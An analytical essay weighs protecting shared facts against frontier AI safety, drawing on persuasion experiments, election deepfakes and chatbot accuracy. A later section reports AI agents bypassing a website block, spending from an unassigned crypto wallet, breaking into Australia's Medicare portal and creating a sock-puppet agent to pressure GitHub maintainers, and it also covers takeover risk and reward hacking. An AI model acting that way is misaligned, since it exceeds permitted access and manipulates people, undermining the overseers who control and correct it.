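It is less clear how much of the harm AI governance could prevent. The stampede at Oxford Circus, the run on Metro Bank and the Southport riots did not depend on generative AI, and a faster official statement might have helped more in Southport than any rule about AI models. The invented crises have a different weakness, because organisers who ask experts how failures of knowledge could start or worsen a crisis will naturally get scenarios where that happens. Seger says similar exercises anticipated the communication failures of the COVID-19 pandemic and events resembling the Southport riots. That is encouraging, but a fair test would also count the predictions that failed.

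In her 2023 paper, Seger bases her case on the rising level of epistemic security that societies need. She does not consider the current state of knowledge particularly dire, and in 2022 she wrote that the world was in one respect more epistemically secure than ever, because good information had become so easy to produce and share. But if societies need more epistemic security because the dangers they face are growing, reducing those dangers would reduce that need. Stronger safeguards against engineered pandemics, for instance, would mean fewer times when everyone has to believe the health ministry at once.

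The argument is weakest when it moves from saying that protecting shared facts helps with every crisis to saying that it should come first. A measure that reduces ten harms by a tenth of a per cent each may do less good than one that halves the largest. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, wants the UK to treat the information environment as critical democratic infrastructure. That comparison seems about right, because countries protect water, power and telephone networks at the same time and spend more on whichever is in the worst condition.

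### Harm that is already happening

A simpler argument appeals to timing:

1. AI is already damaging shared facts, while catastrophes from frontier models are still forecasts.
2. Governments should deal with harms they can see before harms that may never come.
3. **So** they should deal with information first.

Ressa comes close to this when she says that the dangers of AI are "happening now" and that the loss of a shared reality is not speculation. Batra gives the example of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which falsely told users in the summer of 2024 that ballot deadlines had already passed in nine American states. The claim circulated for more than a week before X corrected it, and five state officials complained that it had reached millions of people.

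One advantage of targeting visible harms is that a government can try a remedy, see whether it works and change it. But a visible harm may still be smaller than an uncertain one. For example, a certain loss of 2 units is smaller than a 5% chance of losing 100, which averages 5 units. By the time the larger loss becomes visible, it may also be too late to reverse. Ressa herself acknowledged this at the same briefing, when she said that policy fails when it waits for evidence and that mistakes with AI are not always reversible.

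The distinction between present and future harm has also weakened since 2021. Bengio told the briefing about recent cybersecurity problems and growing evidence of AI systems acting deceptively. In February 2026, Seger wrote in Tech Policy Press that AI agents were outperforming highly skilled hackers. Prioritizing present harms therefore now includes prioritizing some of the frontier-safety agenda.

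### Harm from accurate answers

The newest of the four arguments concerns harm that could continue even if chatbots stopped making mistakes. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue along these lines:

1. Conventional safety work checks whether an AI system's outputs are acceptable.
2. Fluent, finished answers lead people and institutions to stop weighing evidence for themselves.
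3. This does harm even when the answers are correct.
4. **So** checking outputs is not enough, and governments must also regulate how people rely on AI.

The term "epistemia" describes a condition in which plausible language takes the place of evaluation. A search engine leaves the user to compare documents that may disagree, while a chatbot combines them into one answer, which may hide the disagreement. If a patient sees three doctors to get three opinions, but all three put the case to the same AI system and repeat its answer, the patient has really had one opinion. That answer will usually be right, but when it is wrong, none of the doctors will notice.

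Quattrociocchi and colleagues want rules about where an AI answer may replace human judgement. In high-stakes work, a person with clear responsibility would have to review the answer. Developers and organisations would also disclose their use of AI, along with details such as whether the system checked its sources and could have declined to answer.

This is a good reason to widen AI governance, but it doesn't show that protecting shared facts should come first. Quattrociocchi and colleagues themselves call the current focus on outputs "necessary but insufficient". They also describe safety work as emphasizing toxic content, malicious use and direct harms, which only partly fits the frontier-safety view. People who fear loss of control already doubt that good outputs prove much, since a model could behave well during a test and badly afterwards. They also have their own reason to worry about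 reliance on AI, because an overseer who accepts a system's fluent reports without checking them cannot restrain it.

People also depend on pilots, pharmacists and encyclopaedias without checking their work, and are mostly better off for it. On this argument, AI differs because licensing, peer review and second opinions provide checks on human experts, and a single AI interface could displace those checks. That seems right, but the harm then depends on whether the checks survive. The paper is conceptual and does not measure how much checking people have already given up.

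### Illustrative calculation: how much must information help?

All four arguments leave open how much protecting information would reduce other AI harms. Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose two programmes cost the same. The information programme averts 2 units of harm directly. Governments also expect 100 units of harm from other AI risks, and better information cuts that by a fraction *m*. The frontier-safety programme averts 5 units. The information programme does more good only if

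2 + 100*m* > 5, or *m* > 3%.

If *m* is 1%, the information programme averts 3 units and loses. If *m* is 5%, it averts 7 and wins.

Three per cent is harder to reach than it may sound, because the frontier-safety programme, which exists to reduce those 100 units, removes only 5% of them. The information programme has to be three-fifths as effective at the same job while working indirectly. Assuming larger other risks does not necessarily favour the information programme. If they total 1,000 units and the frontier-safety programme still removes 5%, it averts 50 units, and *m* must exceed 4.8%.

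*m* can be broken into three parts. Suppose better government decisions could remove half of the other risks, bad information accounts for a fifth of the failure to make those decisions, and the programme repairs 30% of the bad information. Then *m* is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 3%. Someone who thinks governments fail to act mainly because a few companies hold so much power would use a figure lower than one-fifth, and the information programme would then rank below the alternative.

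Frontier safety may also protect information. Testing a model before release could stop people from using it to hack newsrooms, and preventing an attack on the grid keeps phones and broadcasters working. If the frontier-safety programme also delivers a share *f* of what the information programme would achieve, the information programme achieves more overall only if (1 − *f*)(2 + 100*m*) > 5.

| Share of the information benefits that frontier safety also delivers (*f*) | *m* must exceed |
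|---|---|
| 0% | 3% |
| 25% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 8% |
| 75% | 18% |

Overlap can also help the information programme. Seger lists seven areas for government action: cybersecurity, AI risk management, local news, media literacy, provenance, crisis rules for platforms and government preparedness. Including the first two would raise *m*, although supporters of frontier safety could fairly reply that those two already belong to their own programme.

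Ressa, Seger and Chesterman give no figure for *m*. Their arguments make it likely that a well-designed programme would have a positive effect, but a badly designed one could have a negative effect. Chesterman warns that the UN would quickly lose authority in this area if people came to see it as a means of censorship. A government that lost trust in that way would find it harder to get its warnings about AI across. Researchers could measure parts of *m*, for example by comparing how quickly people obey flood warnings in towns with and without a local newspaper. Estimating how much the chance of an AI catastrophe would fall with better information is far harder, because there is no record of past catastrophes to compare.

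## How much damage has been measured so far?

Researchers have measured some kinds of damage well and others barely at all. In experiments, a chatbot that argues openly with someone for a few minutes can noticeably change that person's opinion. The effect looks much smaller in everyday use, and nobody has yet convincingly shown that AI changed the result of an election. A slow loss of trust across society would be the hardest damage to detect, so the lack of evidence for it is only weakly reassuring.

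### Persuasion in paid conversations

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest experiments on AI persuasion. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 AI models about political issues from a list of 707. They rated their agreement with related statements from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Models told only to be as persuasive as they could moved opinion by 8.3 points, while those told to use facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. These are points on the agreement scale, so a ten-point effect does not mean that one person in ten switched sides.

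The way developers trained a model affected its persuasiveness more than its size or its ability to tailor messages to each reader, the two things people often worry about. The researchers estimated that a model built with ten times as much computing power would be only 1.6 points more persuasive, whereas two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but given different later training, differed by 3.5 points. Giving the model personal information about the user added about 0.4 points. Conversation made a much bigger difference. A chat with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and a month later people still showed between 36% and 42% of the original change.

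The team also checked 466,769 factual claims from these conversations, using an AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals. About 81% of the claims were accurate. For the newer version of GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% to 62% when it had to argue using facts. The team estimates that a chatbot combining the most persuasive features in the experiments would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start, but about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The inaccuracy doesn't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. People may still believe the false claims, however.

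*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI is more persuasive than skilled people in typed conversation. Its persuasiveness would be less worrying if a good human debater could match it.

### From opinions to signatures

People who change their opinion may not act on it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured action directly, with 14,779 adults in the UK and eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. Each person talked with an AI model for about seven minutes about a petition or, in the control group, a neutral topic. Signing required going to a separate website, entering a name and email address, and agreeing to receive updates. The persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment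 and by 19.7 in the second.

Facts and evidence were especially effective at changing opinions but were the least effective of eight strategies for collecting signatures, adding 16.2 points compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies. The change in opinion came mostly from people who had not supported the cause, whereas the chatbot gained the extra signatures mainly by getting existing supporters to act.

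The researchers found no correlation between how much an approach changed opinions and how many petition signatures it produced. They had only 15 combinations of model and instruction to compare in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation. Signing a petition also takes little effort, and the participants were paid to have the conversation.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

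Few people debate issues like nuclear disarmament with a chatbot, so a company that secretly wanted to influence its users' political views would have to do it during everyday conversations about things like recipes and tax returns. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how well that works.

Researchers built a working chatbot service and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks to get comfortable with it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used the same chatbot without those instructions. After eight weeks, one of these groups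 also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view, as in an ordinary survey experiment.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income as the topic to give the hidden persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, and it fits easily into talk about work and money. Even so, only a third of the covert group had encountered the subject after five weeks. The team then added an economic news story and some suggested topics to everyone's screen, which raised the figure to 60%.

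| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the argument | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |
| Increase in users' sense that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

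A standard deviation measures how spread out people's answers are. An effect of 0.36 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of a group of 100 to about 64th place, while 0.034 would move them to about 51st. The hidden effect is also uncertain. The plausible range for the change in support for the monthly payment runs from 1.6 points in the wrong direction to 3.7 points in the right direction.

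### Why one conversation did more than eight weeks

Some of the tenfold gap comes from how rarely the subject came up. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its side by 51 percentage points. If those people had moved as far as people did in the open conversation, the whole group would have moved by about 0.18 standard deviations (0.51 × 0.36), but it moved by only 0.034. The subject's rarity therefore cut the effect roughly in half, and the hidden arguments' weaker effect on the people who heard them cut it by another factor of five.

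A passing remark about basic income is a weaker argument than several minutes of facts, and more remarks didn't seem to increase the effect. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats offered the fewest, but their opinions shifted no more.

Timing probably explains part of why the hidden remarks had a weaker effect. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas a hidden remark could be weeks old by the final survey. If opinions about basic income fade at the rate Hackenburg and colleagues observed, the open conversation's effect would shrink from 0.36 to about 0.14 within a month, which is four times the hidden effect rather than ten. The hidden effect was also larger, at about 0.1, among people whose chats had offered an opening for a hidden remark in the last 24 hours, although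 those people were not a random group.

A less restrained company could have a larger effect by training the model to persuade, where Velez and colleagues only changed its instructions, or by raising politics more often. But even in this experiment, users of the persuasive version found it more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. The experiment also gave the chatbot more chances to persuade by paying participants to have at least ten conversations a week. Political openings are rare in ordinary use. Anthropic found that elections and voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in the last week of September 2026, weeks before a national election.

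These results make secret mass persuasion by a chatbot look less dangerous than the survey experiments suggested. They don't rule out a one-point shift, which can decide a close race. AI persuasion can also correct false beliefs. In nine trials that the same researchers cite, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average.

### Exposure, belief and votes in 2024

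Claims about AI and elections often mix up how many people saw something, how many believed it and how many voted differently because of it. Suppose a fake clip reaches a million voters, 100,000 believe it and 2,000 change their vote. The headline "Deepfake reaches a million voters" would be accurate, but only the 2,000 changed votes would affect the result.

After the 2024 elections, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay reviewed the evidence in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* and judged that many commentators' earlier fears of great damage from AI went well beyond the evidence. In their view, more plentiful or more realistic misinformation changes little if few people see it and most voters have long-standing loyalties.

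The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 election deepfakes that the magazine *Wired* had collected in 2024 and found no intent to deceive in half of them. In Venezuela, for instance, journalists used AI-generated presenters so that the government could not identify and punish them. Kapoor and Narayanan also estimated that making the deceptive ones without AI would usually have cost a few hundred dollars at most.

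The best-known American case, a robocall that used a fake recording of President Joe Biden's voice, fits that description. A New Orleans street magician told reporters that the recording took 20 minutes and $1 to make, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. A human impressionist would have cost more, but a political consultant could still have afforded one. PolitiFact also found that AI did not drive the two big false stories of the campaign's last weeks, including the claim that immigrants were eating people's pets.

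This is good evidence that AI did not transform the elections of 2024, but weaker evidence about later ones. A collection of known deepfakes leaves out any that nobody recognised. The difference between paying $1 and $300 for a recording also matters much more to someone who wants 10,000 different recordings than to someone who wants one.

### The 2026 midterms

American campaigns used far more AI in 2026. *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) counted political advertisements made or enhanced with AI tools. The project identified them through news reports, disclaimers and its own staff's checks for signs of AI. In May it had found 33 advertisements, with total spending of about $20 million. By 4 September it had found 164, with total spending of just under $80 million. Republican candidates and pro-Republican groups paid for 80% of the advertisements,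 and 69% had no disclaimer about AI.

*Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that the project's count had risen to 220 advertisements by October. After the vote, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) cited a total from the fact-checking organisation Poynter of $187 million, more than 3,000 times the spending in the 2024 cycle. The ratio is so large partly because 2024 spending was low, at an implied total of only about $60,000.

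These totals are probably too low, because no federal rule makes campaigns disclose their use of AI and some uses leave no visible trace. They also don't measure deception, since they count an advertisement with an AI-generated sunset alongside a deepfake of an opponent. Spending reflects how hard campaigns tried to reach voters, which is at best a rough guide to exposure.

In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR, Javaid (2026) assessed the campaign after the election. The party that paid for most of the AI advertisements lost heavily, and Republican strategists told NPR that campaigns were still learning how to use the technology. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the year's most deepfaked candidates, won a Senate race in Texas.

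Those results count against any claim that AI advertisements were decisive, but they can't show that the advertisements had no effect. Talarico might have won by more without the deepfakes, and the Republicans might have lost by more without their advertisements. A better reason to expect a small effect is that political advertising in general has one. Velez and colleagues cite 59 experiments on campaign advertisements that found this, whatever the message and whoever saw it. AI makes advertisements cheaper to produce, but viewers still can't talk to them, and conversation made chatbots persuasive in the British experiments.

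### Did deepfakes heavily influence any election?

The UN's scientific panel went further in its July report, stating that deepfakes had heavily influenced some elections. Supporting that claim would require evidence of how people would have voted without the deepfakes, not just evidence that a deepfake spread widely or that many people believed it.

Slovakia's September 2023 election is probably the most cited example. Two days before the vote, a fake recording circulated in which the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia seemed to discuss rigging the election. The party had been ahead in some polls, and it lost. The recording may not have caused the loss, because exit polls taken after it had spread also put the party ahead. If even the exit polls overstated the party's support, the earlier polls may have done so as well, and its support may not have collapsed at the last minute.

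The recording could still have changed some votes, but neither the Slovak case nor the American evidence from 2024 and 2026 shows an effect large enough to justify the panel's word "heavily". It would be safer to say that deepfakes circulated widely before some elections, with unknown effects on the results.

### What chatbots tell voters

People increasingly ask chatbots about elections, so the accuracy of the answers matters. Between February and August 2026, researchers at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories. They asked six chatbots about rigged voting machines, mass voter fraud and similar claims, and kept pressing when the chatbots disagreed. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that all six consistently declined to endorse the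 claims.

This surprised Lawrence Norden, one of the researchers, who had expected flattery. He told Hendrix (2026), in an interview for *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that the chatbots did flatter people, often by praising their patriotism, but then told them the evidence was against them. He thinks this may work better than telling people they are idiots.

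The details were much less reliable than the conclusions. Half of all responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and one in three contained a factual error. Claude, for example, correctly explained why bribing a single election worker would not rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. Some of the links were broken only because the federal government had taken the pages down.

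Other tests found the same resistance to familiar falsehoods. ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, tested chatbots on misleading election claims for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). No chatbot affirmed the claims more than 4% of the time, but Google's Gemini gave an ambiguous or hedging answer to 18% of them, and Meta's Muse Spark to 22%. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters asked chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had actually shelled. Every chatbot pointed out the mistake in the question.

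New falsehoods are harder for chatbots to identify. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that the video had links to Russia and that AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its claims. When a story is a few hours old, a chatbot may find no fact-check, and most of what has been written may repeat the false version. Norden is fairly relaxed about this because election conspiracy theories tend to recycle the same themes. Claims about mail ballots and voting machines do, but an invented accusation against a particular candidate can be new.

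Chatbots also make mistakes about ordinary news. In 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded about 3,000 answers from AI assistants for the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with the sources. The newest models may well do better, but the Brennan Center's 2026 results suggest that citations are still a weak point. A false citation for a sound conclusion does little immediate harm, but it makes the answer harder for a careful reader to check, and the ability to check claims is part of what information integrity is supposed to protect.

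### Fake pictures and real ones

The Brennan Center's researchers also asked AI tools to make fake evidence. Every tool they tried produced some convincing fakes, including an image of a person stuffing a pile of ballots into a drop box and a government memo about millions of ineligible voters. Most of the chatbots refused to write 100 prompts for more fakes like these, but Grok complied. When the researchers asked chatbots whether the fakes were authentic, most answered incorrectly, even about images they had generated themselves.

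When the researchers repeated the image tests in October, just before the election, they found real improvement at only one of the companies behind the six image generators (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026, *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*). ChatGPT now answered such requests with cartoons, but Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its pictures, and Meta's tool produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April.

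These tests measure what someone could do, so they can't show how often people make such pictures. They also can't show how many voters believe them, because no voter saw the Brennan Center's fakes. They do show that a person who asks a chatbot to check a suspicious picture is likely to get bad advice.

There is less evidence about whether people have stopped trusting genuine recordings. The political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the liar's dividend on more than 15,000 American adults, who read or watched reports of real political scandals and then saw the politicians dismiss them as fake. The denials won back some support against written reports but were largely ineffective against video. They also didn't reduce general trust in the media.

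That is encouraging, but the researchers ran their experiments before convincing AI video was common, when people may have trusted video because they thought it was hard to fake. Repeating the experiments now would be one of the cheapest ways to find out whether the liar's dividend has grown.

### Influence operations that companies disclose

AI companies sometimes report that they have caught people using their products for propaganda. In its first such report, in May 2024, OpenAI described five operations and said its tools did not seem to have given any of them a meaningfully larger audience.

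A more recent case looks more serious. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write articles under their names. As Ahmed recounts, they aimed to place almost 100 of these stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world, and legitimate outlets published some of them. Publishing this way is worse than posting from fake accounts that nobody follows, because readers have some reason to trust what a real newspaper prints. Editors also failed to check who the reporters were, though they could have asked to speak to them.

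Disclosures like this are useful evidence that operations exist and of how they work, but poor evidence of how common they are. A company can report only what it detects, it chooses what to publish, and it cannot see what people do with models that run on their own computers. If OpenAI reports twice as many operations next year, propaganda may have doubled, or the company's investigators may have become better at finding it. A count of published articles also doesn't measure how many people read and believed them.

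### Changes that current methods would miss

Experiments compare people who receive something with people who don't, so even a well-run experiment could miss a change that affects everyone. Suppose AI fakes make the whole country slightly more suspicious of video. The control group would become more suspicious too, and the difference between the groups would stay at zero.

Slow changes are also hard to measure because eight-week experiments can miss them. The final survey in the experiment on basic income covered 2,566 people and could reliably detect an effect of about 0.05 standard deviations. If AI reduced trust by 0.01 standard deviations a month, the loss after eight weeks would be about 0.02, which a study of that size would probably miss. After five years it would be 0.6, a bigger change than the open conversation produced. Nobody knows whether AI is reducing trust at anything like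 that rate.

Surveys that run for decades can detect slow changes, but they can't easily identify the cause. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of trust in the mass media fell from around 70% in the 1970s to 28% in 2025. Most of that fall came before ChatGPT existed. If the figure drops further, the cause might be AI, politicians who attack the press, or the press itself. Simon and Altay suggest that alarming talk about AI and elections could also reduce people's trust in democracy. Surveys would then record a real loss of trust caused by the warnings rather than by deepfakes.

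Some of the most important events also leave no record. Nobody counts the honest witnesses who didn't post a video because they expected people to call it fake, or the stories a local paper didn't investigate because it could no longer afford a reporter.

Researchers could do better by following the same people for years and by comparing countries, since companies often launch AI products in some countries before others. If trust in news fell faster wherever AI summaries arrived first, that would be much stronger evidence than a national trend. The comparison has to start while some places still don't have the product, and popular AI products spread quickly.

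## Does putting information first neglect catastrophic and technical risks?

People who hold the frontier-safety view object that a government focused on protecting shared facts would be working on the wrong problem. They argue that some catastrophes are permanent, that most information remedies could not stop one, that time may be short, and that much of the harm to information has a technical cause developers could fix in training. The argument about remedies holds up best. The arguments about permanence and time are only as strong as the risk estimates behind them, and the argument about training applies to only some information harms.

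### Harm that nobody can undo

Societies have recovered from propaganda, but they could not recover from extinction. The Nazi government controlled German newspapers and radio for twelve years, yet within five years of its defeat West Germans were voting in free elections. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, consider extinction the likely result if developers soon build AI that far surpasses people, because nobody knows how to control such a system. Their paper is among the strongest statements of the case for putting catastrophic risks first, and their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has worked on this danger for more than two decades.

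Permanence matters even if the yearly harm is no worse. Suppose an information crisis lowers a country's welfare by 10 units a year and takes eight years to repair, for a total loss of 80. If the country would otherwise have lasted another 200 years, a permanent loss of 10 units a year would total 2,000. A 5% chance of that loss (100 units on average) is worse than the certain crisis, but a 3% chance (60 units) is not, so anyone who makes this objection still has to estimate the probability.

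One reply is that saying West Germany "recovered" ignores the people who died. It became a democracy after a war that killed tens of millions, and propaganda helped to start that war. Damage to knowledge might also be permanent, as in the information collapse that Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet modelled. Barnett and Scher themselves list a stable global dictatorship among their catastrophes, which would presumably depend on controlling what people know.

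These replies show that information harms can be very large, but not that they are as bad as extinction. A society that has lost its shared facts still has people who might re-establish them.

### What information remedies cannot stop

Labeling AI-generated pictures does not stop a program from searching a hospital's network for a way in, and attacks of that kind became more common in the autumn of 2026. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 breach reports in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, and many of them probably involved AI, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026).

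The British agency also said that the attacks were faster and cheaper rather than new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. So the remedy for most of these attacks is ordinary security work, which isn't specific to either camp's programme. Pathogens are a harder problem, and Barnett and Scher doubt that defensive technology can keep up, because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against. Trusted health advice would save lives after an attack but wouldn't stop anyone from releasing the pathogen.

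AI systems have already ignored restrictions. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour by its own models and *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company had disclosed 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June. In one, a government website blocked an agent's request, but the agent got round the controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model under test found a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it and spent money from it to finish its task. Both models wrote down doubts about the ethics of their actions but went ahead anyway.

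The best-known case involved Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal. OpenAI's researchers had asked an agent to look into public spending on medicines, and when it couldn't get the figures, it tried other techniques until it broke into the portal. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached non-public files but that investigators had found no evidence it saw personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident unacceptable and ordered an urgent review.

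These cases caused little direct harm, and none shows an AI system resisting shutdown. But the agents worked around restrictions to finish ordinary tasks, and better media literacy would not have prevented that.

The information-first side can reply that people also failed to find out in time. The Australian break-in happened in June. OpenAI says it learned of the break-in in August, and it emailed a general government mailbox on 10 September. Australia's cyber security centre heard five days later. Australia therefore went at least ten weeks without knowing about the breach. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that the most serious failures are often like this, with an AI system making a mistake and people less able to notice and correct mistakes because of how they have come to use AI. It counts the wider information environment as one layer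 of AI safety because future oversight depends on it.

An AI system might also attack shared facts to escape control. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings, described an example from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. A Claude agent had posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a challenge, and the project's maintainers stood in its way. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that the agent created a second agent, which posed as a user of the product and vouched for the request. This synthetic consensus was aimed at a handful of people, but Christiano thinks a more capable system could do the same to a whole country. In a lecture covered in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), he said that if a government tried to shut such a system down, the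 system could confuse people about what was happening, so that an ordinary person could not tell whether AI was to blame or a government abusing AI.

This reply works for only a small part of the information programme. Monitoring logs, timely incident reports and honest test results would have helped in the OpenAI cases. The UN's principles ask developers to admit independent auditors, so the two programmes overlap on audits. But labels on pictures, school lessons and support for local newspapers would have made almost no difference. Anyone who wants governments to finish protecting information before turning to anything else has no good answer to this objection.

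### How much time is there?

Christiano opened his Toronto lectures in November 2026, soon after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, by warning that the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots" and a president who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as an ordinary person trying to stop the American military. A week later, in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the risk over the next year at about 10%, and higher if developers race ahead without precautions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year.

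Education takes longer to work. A seven-year-old who starts media-literacy lessons in 2027 cannot vote until 2038. Rebuilding a region's newspapers, or the public's trust in them, could take as long.

Christiano's 10% covers a single year. If the risk stayed constant from year to year, which is a strong assumption, the chance of avoiding a takeover for long enough to benefit from a slow reform would look like this:

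| Risk of takeover each year | No takeover within 5 years | No takeover within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% |

A reform that needs ten years will very probably have enough time if the risk of catastrophe is 1% a year, but probably won't if it is 10%. The objection therefore depends heavily on a risk that nobody can measure. Christiano knows the field well, but he was speaking as a private citizen, and he admitted that few people share his view that companies should stop improving their training algorithms for now.

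Some information measures are also quick. A company needs only an afternoon to tell its chatbot to put accuracy ahead of agreement, and a government can agree with platforms in advance how to share warnings in an emergency. Some safety measures would take much longer. Barnett and Scher want the world to be able to halt frontier AI development, and they think the research needed to resume it safely might take decades. Even meeting Christiano's more modest demand, that AI companies first secure their secrets against theft, would take months and possibly a year.

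So short timelines favour quick measures over slow ones, whichever programme they belong to. This still counts more against the information-first view, because many of its central reforms are slow. But it isn't a reason to abandon those reforms, since the seven-year-old will need those lessons if Christiano turns out to be wrong.

### One flaw in training, two kinds of harm

The technical objection starts from how developers train models. They reward a model when a person or an automated grader approves of its output, even if the output fails at the task. This is how chatbots become sycophantic, and it may also teach agents to cheat where the grader won't notice. Yoshua Bengio suspects this explains some of OpenAI's incidents. In a September 2026 essay that Forlini quotes, he wrote that when a scoring program misses the cheating, "it pays out anyway", and the model becomes more likely to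 cheat next time.

If sycophancy and rogue agents share a cause, better training would reduce both. A government that treated false answers as a media problem would then be paying fact-checkers to correct errors that engineers could have prevented.

Bengio thinks developers can build AI to be honest. In 2025 he founded the non-profit LawZero to develop what he calls Scientist AI, a system that would explain observations and estimate how likely statements are to be true. It would have no goals to pursue in the world and no reason to please anyone. It could answer questions, check another AI's plans and block those that looked too dangerous. If it worked, it would serve both information integrity and control, but nobody has yet shown that such a system can match the most capable agents.

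Better training would not remove every false impression either. Kasneci and Kasneci describe "legitimacy laundering", in which a system cites a real document for a claim that the document doesn't support. More accurate models would do this less often, but users also need to see the exact passage and have time to read it. Kasneci and Kasneci want high-stakes systems to display the evidence, show where sources conflict, and decline to answer when the record is weak. These features depend partly on decisions about product design and working practices.

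Several other information harms occur when the model works properly. Newspapers lose readers even to accurate AI summaries, and an image generator that follows instructions exactly makes better fakes for people who want them. Companies also have a commercial reason to leave some flattery in their models, so reducing it requires changing incentives as well as code.

### Catastrophe by accumulation

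The discussion so far treats catastrophe and information damage as separate, which some philosophers of risk think is a mistake. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could never recover. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive AI existential risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that gradually weaken a society's resilience, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

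Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals control large numbers of insecure household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has thrown many people out of work. None of these problems is catastrophic alone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, and people who already distrust their governments and neighbours riot instead of cooperating. Countries cannot organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

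Suppose a country can absorb a shock of size 100, and AI-related disruptions reduce that capacity by 6% each year. After ten years it can absorb a shock of about 54, so a blackout of size 60, which it could have survived at the start, would now make it collapse.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh includes feedback that makes matters worse but none that makes them better. People notice damage, organise against it and change the rules. If they repair two-thirds of the damage each year, the yearly loss falls to 2%, and after ten years the country can still absorb a shock of 82. Jedlička is not entirely reassured, because the struggle over AI could itself cause serious upheaval.

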